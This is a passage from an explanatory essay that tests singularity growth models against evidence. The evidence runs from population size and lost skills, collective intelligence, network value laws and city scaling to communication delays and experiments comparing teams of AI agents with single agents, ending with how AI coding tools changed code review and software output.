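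None of this fits a simple product of number and quality, because a neuron's contribution also depends on where it sits and how quickly it can reach others. But human evolution supports the product's implication that extra nodes are worth more when each node works better. Yudkowsky points out that if more efficient brain algorithms had only replaced neurons, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk to save energy. They grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra neurons more valuable. He adds that this gives almost no information about the size of the effect. Roth's comparison cannot supply an exponent either, because the species it covers differ in many other ways.

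### Population size and lost skills

Human populations are closer to what the growth models describe. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers an explanation for why Tasmanians seem to have lost tools. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people no longer fished and had about two dozen kinds of tools, while Aboriginal people across the strait had hundreds.

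In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. More people mean more attempts, so the best attempt is likely to be better. For a population of N, average skill changes in each generation by

s(ln N + 0.577) − c

where c is how far a typical copy falls short and s is how widely the copies vary. Skill rises only if the population exceeds a critical size, which depends on the ratio of c to s. If c is seven times s, about 600 people are enough to maintain the skill. If c is nine times s, it takes about 4,600. A population of 4,000 could then keep its simple tools and gradually lose its difficult ones, although nobody had become less intelligent.

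In Kremer's model, ten times as many people produce ten times as many ideas, whereas in Henrich's, the rate at which skill improves depends on the logarithm of population, so each tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount. Suppose that skill is the logarithm of technology, A, and that population rises in proportion to technology. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to A ln A, minus a term for losses. Above the critical population size, this gives double exponential growth, which has no singularity date. Population size could therefore matter for culture in the way Henrich proposes without growth being hyperbolic.

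In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the traditional fishing and shellfishing tools of ten island societies with similar environments and a shared cultural ancestry. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, where 8,000 people had only 19 kinds.

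A power law through the ten islands has an exponent of about 0.27, so ten times the population goes with a little under twice as many kinds of tools. In Jones's model, the long-run level of technology rises with research effort to the power λ/β. If the islands' exponent is read as λ/β, then β is nearly four times λ, not far from the figure for modern economies. This may be a coincidence, because a count of tools does not measure how productive they are. Better fishing tools could also have fed more people, as the feedback loop predicts, so the correlation does not measure the effect of population alone.

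Experiments can separate the effect of group size on technology from the effect of technology on group size. Derex, Beugin and colleagues, in *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013), assigned 366 men to groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 for a computer game. After watching demonstrations, the players could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net, and could learn from other members of their group. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, improved existing designs more often and were more likely to retain both skills. Since the experimenters set the size of each group, better tools could not have made the groups larger. But going from 2 players to 16 is very different from going from 4,000 people to 40,000, and the experiment did not let successful groups grow.

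In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues challenge the wider claim. They object that the models assume people learn from the best craftsman in the whole population, when people in many traditional societies learn mainly from their parents. Without this assumption, the effect of population size can disappear. Studies of hunter-gatherers often find that toolkits depend on the environment, with more elaborate tools where food is less reliable, and find no clear effect of population size. For the distant past, population estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth came before new technology.

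Henrich and other defenders reply that the models concern the number of people who share information, which can differ greatly from the number who live in a region. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory harder to test, since archaeologists can rarely measure who learned from whom. The evidence is fairly good that very small, isolated groups find it hard to keep difficult skills. It is much weaker for a general law that relates technology to population, and weaker still for the exponent such a law would need. (The next section discusses links between groups.)

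### Do capable members make capable groups?

These studies vary the number of people. Psychologists have also studied groups of similar size to find out how much their performance depends on each member's ability. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources.

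Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, just as individuals do on the parts of an intelligence test. In the first study, of 40 groups, a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, a narrower use of the term than elsewhere in the singularity debate. The average intelligence of the members correlated only 0.15 with the factor. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people dominated the conversation.

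If this is right, node quality, measured by how well each member does alone, is a poor predictor of what a group can do. But in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), which covered three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the links Woolley's team had reported between a group's success and equal turn-taking or the number of women in it.

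A larger analysis by Riedl, Kim and colleagues, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), tends to support the original finding. They combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,349 groups and again found a general factor, which was better predicted by how members worked together than by their individual skill. Woolley was one of the researchers, so this is not a fully independent replication, but the sample is many times larger than that of Bates and Gupta. Individual ability probably matters more than the first study suggested, but does not by itself determine how a group performs. None of these studies can supply a value for λ or μ, because their small groups worked on short tasks with known scoring methods, whereas researchers spend years on unsolved problems.

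## Communication speed and network effects

Two groups with the same number of equally able members can still differ in how many of them can talk to one another, and how quickly. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, and it becomes more useful as other people buy them. This is a network effect, a gain that each member of a network gets from being connected to other members. If the gain rises fast enough as the network grows, it could turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth.

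### Three laws for the value of a network

Bob Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, a system for linking computers, proposed the best-known law of network value. In a network with n members, each can connect to n − 1 others. If all connections are equally valuable, the network's value is proportional to n(n − 1), or roughly n². Metcalfe recalls in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking* that he used the argument on a slide around 1980 to win over early users of Ethernet. The cost of the equipment rises only in proportion to n, so a network that isn't worth buying for five computers may be worth buying for fifty.

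The computer scientist David Reed counted groups instead of pairs. Each person can be in or out of a group, so n people can form about 2^n groups, which is about a thousand for ten people and a billion for thirty. If every possible group has the same value, each new member doubles the value of the network. But a network of 300 people has more possible groups than there are atoms in the observable universe, and almost none of those groups will ever meet.

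Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) argue that both laws are large overestimates and that value grows like n log n. Most people often talk to their family and a few colleagues, and never talk to most of the other people they could call. As GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, explains the argument, the value of further contacts probably falls off as a power law. Suppose that your second most useful contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. All n − 1 contacts together are then worth

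1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)

which is close to ln n. With n users, the total is about n ln n. The three laws give very different results when a network grows from a thousand to a million members:

| Law | What it counts | Value grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No network effect (n) | Members | 1,000 |
| Odlyzko and Tilly (n log n) | Contacts, weighted by usefulness | 2,000 |
| Metcalfe (n²) | Pairs | 1,000,000 |
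| Reed (2^n) | Possible groups | a number with about 300,000 digits |

The n log n law holds only if a contact's usefulness is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the hundredth contact is worth a hundredth of the first. If usefulness falls more slowly, as one divided by the square root of rank, the hundredth contact is worth a tenth of the first and the network's total value grows as n^1.5. If it falls faster, as one divided by the square of rank, the hundredth contact is worth a ten-thousandth of the first and the total is proportional to n, so a large network has no advantage per member.

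In 2006, Odlyzko, Tilly and Bob Briscoe made the case against Metcalfe's law in *IEEE Spectrum*. *Metcalfe's Law overestimates value* (2006) quotes their description of the law as one of the most "dangerously influential" ideas of the Internet boom. They also point out that if networks with m and n members merge, the law gives each side the same gain, mn. Large and small networks should therefore be equally keen to connect, but large ones often refuse or ask for payment. This suggests that the law is wrong but does not prove it, since a large network may refuse because it hopes to take the small one's customers.

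### What measurements can show

Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, compared the laws of network value with the two companies' records. They used revenue as the measure of value and found that n², the square of the number of users, fitted best. The companies' costs also rose roughly in proportion to n².

Facebook's later figures show that revenue is a doubtful measure of a network's value. From 2014 to 2021 its monthly users rose from 1.39 billion to 2.91 billion, and its revenue from $12.5 billion to $118 billion. For that growth in users, Metcalfe's law predicts a little over four times the revenue, and n log n a little over twice. Revenue actually rose more than ninefold, which would make value proportional to the cube of the number of users. More plausibly, the company got better at selling advertisements and began to earn money from Instagram.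 Similar changes could have made n² fit the earlier years.

Even a perfect measure of a network's value to its users would not measure its power to solve problems. A weekly call to a grandmother is valuable but doesn't lead to inventions, whereas a single message between two biologists might lead to a vaccine that benefits millions of people who have never used the network. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* models problem-solving more directly. When everyone in the model can learn from everyone else, the population's ability to accumulate culture grows with the logarithm of its size, much as skill does in Henrich's model of Tasmania. This growth is far slower than n log n, so laws about the value of telephones and websites are at best an analogy for the growth of knowledge.

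### Kurzweil's logarithm

Kurzweil relies on this analogy. The appendix to The Singularity Is Near contains a second derivation of double exponential growth, in which W is the world's knowledge about designing and building computers. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, plus an extra term for a network effect:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

He takes the extra term from the n log n law, reasoning that if the Internet doubled in size, its value to him would rise but not double.

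To solve the equation, divide both sides by W. The growth rate of W is then 1 + ln W. Now write u for ln W. The rate at which u changes is the growth rate of W, so

du/dt = 1 + u

This means that 1 + u grows exponentially. If C is its starting value, then u = Ce^t − 1, and

W = exp(Ce^t − 1)

This is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. Kurzweil gives exp(e^t), a slightly different function that solves the equation without the first W on the right-hand side. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion.

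He notes that if he had used Metcalfe's law instead, the equation would have been dW/dt = W², which has a singularity, and that growth in proportion to C^W, the equivalent of Reed's law, has one too. The following table compares his equation with W². In both, W starts at 1 and initially grows at 1% a year.

| Year | With W + W ln W | With W² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 99 | 5.4 | 100 |
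| 100 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 200 | 595 | – |

For the first half-century the curves are almost the same, so measurements from that period would hardly help to choose between them.

Kurzweil prefers the logarithm partly because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But his curve passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, around year 522, so if finite resources rule out the hyperbola, they eventually rule out the double exponential too. His other reason is that past trends look double exponential, but whether they do depends on the data.

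A bigger weakness is that he substitutes knowledge for the number of nodes in the network law. Even Metcalfe's law gives only exponential growth if the number of nodes rises with the square root of knowledge, while the n log n law gives a singularity if it rises with the square of knowledge. Ord describes a case in which the logarithm would be more natural, where each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Growth is then double exponential, but Ord warns that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily change this.

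In Jones's idea production function, the choice of network effect can determine whether there is a singularity. In a labour explosion, where better software runs more AI agents, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6 give a growth exponent r of 0.8, so there is no singularity without a network effect. Under Metcalfe's law, research effort rises as the square of the number of agents, n, which raises r to 1.2 and produces a singularity. A logarithmic network effect multiplies research effort by log n, but a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power, so growth is still slower than exponential. The logarithm would change the outcome only if r were exactly 1 without it.

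### Cities as networks

Cities provide better evidence, because researchers can count inventions as well as users. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected data on hundreds of cities, mostly in the United States, Europe and China. They fitted each quantity Y with a power of population N:

Y = Y₀N^q

If q is above 1, a larger city has more of the quantity per person.

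| Quantity (United States) | q | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs | 1.34 | 27% more |
| New patents | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Homes | 1.00 | no change |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | 15% fewer |

Bettencourt and his colleagues attribute the exponents above 1 to social interaction, which spreads ideas, crime and disease. People also walk faster in larger cities, by about 6% for each doubling of population. In animals, the pace of life slows with size, and an elephant's heart beats much more slowly than a mouse's. This is a problem for a single law of acceleration, since a larger network speeds up life in cities but goes with a slower pace in animals.

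The city exponents are also far below Metcalfe's 2. In a network of about a million people, n log n grows almost like n^1.07, and 1.07 is close to the exponent for wages. City data cannot show whether q is a true power or an approximation to a logarithm, although the answer determines whether there is a singularity. Between 50,000 and 20 million people, N ln N and N^1.073 differ by less than 3% if the two curves agree at both ends, and individual cities vary much more than that.

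Bettencourt and colleagues take the power law at face value and build a growth equation from it. A city spends R a year to maintain each resident and E to add a new one. Whatever income Y remains after maintenance goes into growth, so

dN/dt = (Y₀N^q − RN) / E

The population levels off if q is below 1 and grows exponentially if q is 1. If q is above 1 and income exceeds the cost of maintenance, the population becomes infinite at a finite date. That date is about 50 years away for a city of a million people, and about 38 years away for a city of ten million with q = 1.12.

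The city would run out of resources before reaching the singularity, so it must avoid the singularity or collapse. Bettencourt and his colleagues argue that a major innovation can reset the equation and start a new cycle of growth. But the new cycle begins with a larger population, so it would reach its singularity faster, and the next innovation has to come sooner. If the population doubles in every cycle and q is 1.12, each cycle is 8% shorter than the one before. If the first cycle lasts 50 years, infinitely many cycles would fit into about 630 years, so the innovations would postpone the singularity but not prevent it.

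As evidence, they show that New York City went through successively shorter periods of accelerating growth, which fit q = 1.09. The city's recent history fits less well, since its population grew by only about 12% between 1950 and 2020, from 7.9 million to 8.8 million. The equation assumes that a richer city turns its surplus into more residents, as Malthus assumed for humanity, but New Yorkers have mostly used their surplus to live better.

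### The argument over city statistics

The statistician Cosma Shalizi challenged the power laws in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011). A city with ten times as many people will have roughly ten times the income even if size makes nobody more productive, so a graph of total income against population looks straight with or without a network effect. When Shalizi used income per person, city size explained little of the variation, and a logarithmic curve fitted the data about as well as a power law. He attributed the remaining advantage of large cities to their concentration of specialised, highly productive industries.

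*Urban scaling and the regional divide* finds that population accounts for 99.3% of the variation in total wages between Swedish labour markets, but only 67.8% of the variation in wages per person. Total wages scale with population to the power 1.082. Of the 0.082 above 1, 0.035 comes from a larger share of people having jobs and 0.047 from higher pay. Productive people also move to large cities, and the study concludes that social interaction explains only about half of the effect.

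Bettencourt's group had already defended the use of totals in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (2010), arguing that per-person figures mix the advantage any city of a given size would have with the particular successes and failures of one city. This is a good reason to allow for size when ranking cities, but it doesn't show that the advantage follows a power law. Shalizi's objection leaves the evidence for a modest advantage of size largely intact, but it weakens the case for a singularity much more, because that case depends on the exact form of the curve.

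A growth equation also needs to describe what happens as a single city grows, which comparing large and small cities in the same year may not reveal. *Scaling trajectories of cities* finds that in Sweden a labour market twice as large pays 3.9% more per person, but wages rise by 9.4% when the population of a single labour market doubles. The effect is unreliable in places with fewer than 75,000 people. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* finds an exponent above 1 for the output of Brazilian cities in every year from 1998 to 2014, but Y₀ also kept rising, which means that cities of every size were getting richer. A growing city would therefore have become richer over those years even if its size had no effect.

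### Faster messages

Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes progress in communication as a reduction in friction, meaning anything that wastes energy, goods or information on the way. When a story spreads by word of mouth, each person forgets or changes some details until little of the original remains, whereas a forwarded e-mail loses nothing. If each person in a chain preserves 90% of a message, half of it is gone after about seven people. At 99%, it takes about 69 people to lose half.

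Heylighen estimates that a letter on horseback carried about 0.03 bits of information a second, assuming 10,000 characters and a journey of a month. The telegraph carried about 3 bits a second, the first links between computers in the 1960s about 300, and fibre-optic cables now carry billions. By his count, transmission speed has increased a hundred-billionfold in 200 years. He argues that better communication helps people to innovate and that some of their innovations improve communication further, which could produce hyperbolic growth.

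Heylighen's figures measure capacity rather than delay. A rider with a thousand letters carries a thousand times as much information as a rider with one, but each letter still takes a month. Delay has fallen roughly ten-millionfold, from a month to about a fifth of a second. People can't use most of the extra capacity for reading, since a typical reader takes in about 25 characters, or 200 bits, a second. He recognises the problem of overload. A useful discovery can reach the whole world within days, but it is more likely to get lost among less relevant material.

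Faster communication did not produce hyperbolic growth in the United States between 1870 and the 1990s. American incomes stayed close to the steady trend that Jones found, even as the telephone, radio and computer networks spread. Perhaps growth would have slowed without these technologies, because ideas were getting harder to find.

The equation dA/dt = kA^r helps to explain why faster communication need not create a singularity. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for replies, a telegraph that halves the wait could nearly double the pace of research. That raises k and brings any existing singularity closer, but it can't create one because r stays the same. To raise r, communication would have to keep getting faster as technology advances. Delays can't keep shrinking for long, because nothing travels faster than light. A signal in an optical fibre needs about 0.1 seconds to reach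 the other side of the Earth, and delays on today's networks are already within a few times that limit.

### Faster minds

In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Jacob Cannell argues that a message delay people barely notice could be serious for minds that think much faster. He measures the delay in basic steps of thought, each of which takes a neuron about a thousandth of a second. When messengers took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion steps. Groups developed new ideas faster than they could share them, and their cultures and languages drifted apart. Today a message crosses the world in a few hundred steps, and Cannell thinks cultures are converging.

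Faster thinking would reverse this. At a thousandfold speed-up, a delay of 0.1 seconds feels like 100 seconds, which turns a conversation into something more like an exchange of e-mails. At a millionfold speed-up, a mind experiences a year in about 30 seconds, light seems to move at 300 metres a second, and a distant website takes a day or two to answer. At a billionfold, the wait is several years and light covers only 30 centimetres in each subjective second. (Cannell gives 300 centimetres, which is ten times too much.)

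The faster minds run, the closer together they must be to converse comfortably. If they can tolerate a delay that feels like 0.1 seconds, they can be up to 30 kilometres apart at a thousandfold speed-up, but only 30 metres apart at a millionfold. Speeding up the nodes of a network therefore leaves each one with fewer others close enough for conversation. Cannell concludes that a world government or a single global market would be unlikely at such speeds.

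The handicap is real but smaller than the argument implies. Messages between fast minds would take no longer in real time than they do now, and the minds would get far more work done while they waited. Cannell suggests that they could be housed in one building and keep local copies of most of what they need. Commenters on his post add that a fast mind could slow itself down when it has to wait. The delay matters most in work that needs frequent exchanges with distant partners.

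Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers a society of minds that runs entirely inside a computer. If a faster computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change except that the world outside the computer seems to slow down. Suppose that they double the computer's speed every two years of their own time. By an outside clock, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, with a singularity after four years. By the inhabitants' own clocks, growth stays exponential forever and there is no singularity.

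Cannell's scenario is different because only the minds speed up, while the speed of light stays the same. Hutter argues that such minds can think longer about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but that they also receive less information for each hour of thought. Beyond some point, more thinking about the same evidence may add little. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind has more information when it decides but less time to think.

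Hutter also doubts that simply adding minds makes a society more intelligent. Ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but it is unclear how far this continues as a colony grows. He sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

### The cost of connection

Connections take time to maintain, which limits how much a group gains by adding members. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred people have 4,950 possible channels. Metcalfe's law treats a network's value as proportional to this number of pairs. If everyone works 40 hours a week and spends ten minutes of that time talking with each colleague, the group has the most total time for other work at about 120 members. At 241 members, the conversations take up all 40 hours.

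*On the refutation of Metcalfe's law*, by a referee of the 2006 article, makes a similar point about online networks. As a network grows, it produces more spam, more quarrels and more serious messages than users can manage, until further growth makes it less valuable to them. The referee considers this objection to Metcalfe's law more important than whether a network's value grows as n² or n log n.

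Organisation can reduce the number of communication channels a group needs. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and one person from each team talks to the other teams, they need 495 channels instead of 4,950. If they work through a shared workspace, they need only a hundred, one between each person and the workspace. Heylighen gives the example of Wikipedia, where most contributors to an article have never communicated directly and respond only to changes in the text. He calls this indirect cooperation stigmergy, a word biologists use for the way termites coordinate their building.

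Connections can also do harm even when they take no time or effort to maintain. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), 144 students worked in groups of six to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus, combining three ingredients at a time over 72 rounds. Certain combinations unlocked better ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. To progress beyond the third level, a group had to combine the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

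In the fully connected groups, every player saw the results of all five others after each round. Each partly connected group consisted of three pairs. Each pair worked alone for 36 rounds, and then players took turns visiting other pairs. There were 12 groups of each kind.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 50% | 92% |
| Third ingredient on path B | 33% | 67% |
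| Both | 0% | 58% |

All seven partly connected groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If connection made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the last row would occur about once in 200 such experiments.

The fully connected groups did better at first, because good discoveries spread quickly. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two rounds, so the whole group soon followed the same path. Switching to the other path then meant lower scores for a while, and few players switched. On average, these groups stopped finding better remedies by round 35.

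This is good evidence that extra links can reduce what a group discovers, but the game favoured separation in two ways. It rewarded combining discoveries from different paths, and the pairs could not forget what they had learned. Real groups can forget, as Tasmania seems to show. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* describes how dense connections spread useful innovations faster and make them less likely to die out. Derex and Boyd also discuss an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which better-connected groups did better. In that game, players searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere at any time, so an early choice didn't close off later ones.

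Computer models suggest that the best number of network links depends on the aim. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, more links always raise the highest level of development but reduce the number of different innovations, and the average payoff is highest with an intermediate number. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* likewise finds that well-connected groups become more skilled at fewer things. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, may benefit from an intermediate level of connection, as they live in separate camps with some exchange between them. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines*, they use 32 of the medicinal plants covered in one study, although no single person knew all of them.

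Derex and Boyd expect separation to help only when groups produce innovations faster than innovations spread between them. In Cannell's scenario, distant groups of very fast minds would easily meet this condition. The delays that prevent them from working as one group could also keep them developing different innovations, giving them more to combine when their messages arrive.

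## AI agents as nodes

The effects of number and quality are hard to separate in human societies, because nobody can double the population of an island and keep everything else the same. It is easy with AI agents, which here means language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A laboratory with enough chips can start a thousand copies of an agent within minutes, and it can change their quality by switching to another model.

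*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, a 2023 survey, found that very few researchers had tried large numbers of agents. It predicted that coordination would get harder as the numbers grew. Most of the controlled comparisons date from 2025 and 2026.

### The social account of the next intelligence explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the usual picture of the singularity, in which a single machine mind improves itself, is "almost certainly wrong". They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let each generation build on earlier knowledge without having to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep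 the grain accounts without understanding the whole system's role in the economy.

They expect AI to continue this sequence. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy a different part and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same. They imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. They argue that at that scale, the rules and institutions that organise the agents need as much work as the agents themselves.

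Evans and colleagues draw some of their evidence from single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that these chains often resemble a conversation between several people who question and correct one another, and that amplifying this pattern makes the answers more accurate. The pattern became more common when training rewarded the models only for correct answers, not for reasoning in this way.

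This is a good argument for debate but a weaker one for many agents, because a model that can debate with itself may not need other agents. The history is also an uncertain guide, because people could not redesign their own brains the way AI developers can redesign a model.

### One agent instead of a team

The rival view is that a better single model makes the team unnecessary. Tran and Kiela (2026) give a theoretical reason in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. When one agent reads a set of documents and sends a summary to another, the second agent cannot learn more about the documents than the summary contains. A single agent that reads all the documents avoids this loss, so with the same amount of thinking and perfect use of what it has read, it should do at least as well as the team.

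In tests with three families of models, single agents matched or beat teams of agents on questions that require linking several facts. The argument behind these tests implies that teams can compete when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team uses more computing power.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *PACE* (2026) pools 358 comparisons from earlier experiments and finds that teams scored on average 0.032 lower than one agent answering once. One study supplied half of those comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 0.010 if every study counts equally. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) finds that a three-role team scored 0.015 higher than one agent with the same computing power, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing power, both succeeded on 73.9% of tasks.

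These results are strong evidence that teams are not a low-compute substitute for thinking longer. They are weaker evidence on whether one strong model can replace many weak ones, because they mostly compare a team with a single copy of the same model.

### Which tasks suit a team

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same total budget of working steps. The teams followed four patterns:

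- Independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without checking them.
- In centralised teams, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results.
- In decentralised teams, all the agents debated with one another.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct discussion between members.

The table gives the success rate of one agent, averaged over the models, and the relative change for the best and worst pattern.

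| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

Across all the tasks and patterns, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Much of the variation comes from whether the work divides naturally. In financial analysis, one agent can study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts a wall in three steps. It looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory,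 which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

Better models helped more reliably than larger teams. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, a one-standard-deviation rise in a model's general ability was associated with about 13 percentage points more success. The same rise in the number of agents, measured on a logarithmic scale, was associated with 4 points more, which could easily be due to chance. Since the total budget was fixed, the 4-point figure reflects only the effect of splitting the work among more agents. Adding agents along with more computing power could have a larger effect.

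They also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If so, the number and quality of nodes do not simply multiply, because better nodes make additional ones less useful. Human evolution suggests the opposite about neurons. But success rates cannot exceed 100%, so a strong agent leaves any team less room to improve. The evidence for the 45% threshold is also weaker than they suggest. The finding that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well passes their strictest statistical test, but the term for how single-agent success changes the value of extra agents does not. Decentralised teams also outperformed single agents on office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded on 63% of them.

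### How errors spread

Agents that work together can catch one another's mistakes, but they can also pass mistakes on in their messages. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones.

The 17-fold figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of each run. It does not measure how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

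The comparison also puts independent teams at a disadvantage, because the final step only joined their outputs, whereas a simple vote could have removed some of the mistakes. Still, checking reduced particular kinds of error. Single agents lost track of facts they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Agents in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules, misunderstood messages or got in each other's way in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for centralised teams.

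### From three agents to thirty

As a team of AI agents grows, its performance usually rises at first and then levels off or falls. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. Performance peaked at seven agents with the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked earlier and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents.

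The cost of coordination helps to explain this. For a team of n agents, the number of working turns followed

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

so the number of turns roughly triples when a team grows from five agents to ten. An exponent of 1.724 is close to the exponent of 2 for the number of pairs, which suggests that much of the extra work goes into communication. At ten agents the formula gives 157 turns, compared with about 7 for one agent, though this extends a curve that they fitted to much smaller teams.

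Other studies find a similar limit at different sizes. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams of one, three, five and seven agents 16 tasks from a simulated research environment and let them remember earlier work. Larger teams generally did better, but with one model, three agents did better than five, and costs rose with every increase in size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight agents. This measures efficiency, so a larger team might still produce a better application or finish sooner.

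*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests up to 30 agents and fits an equation for "effective team size", which is the closest these experiments come to measuring duplicated effort directly. It compares agents that debate with agents that only correct themselves and agents that receive meaningless messages, which helps separate the value of communication from that of extra thinking. The main fit uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, so its values may not apply to the much stronger models that laboratories use for research.

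### More code and the same reviewers

Companies have added AI agents on a much larger scale than these experiments did, but as helpers to people. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers.

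The company reached the target after ten months. Active developers went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and their code changes got larger. Because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, and other things changed too, He and colleagues attribute a smaller rise of about 46% to the tools.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. People reviewed 89% of changes before the mandate and 68% by the end, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also became less thorough. The share of changes on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

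The company therefore relieved the bottleneck by giving each change less human attention. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But a count of reversals can miss security holes, failures in use and code that is hard to maintain. AI-written code may also need more attention than usual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

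*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the same problem through to finished products. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows output after adopting three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

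| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, while releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because some commits came from agents that work alone, and these agents cannot publish releases. Without those commits, the rise was about 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

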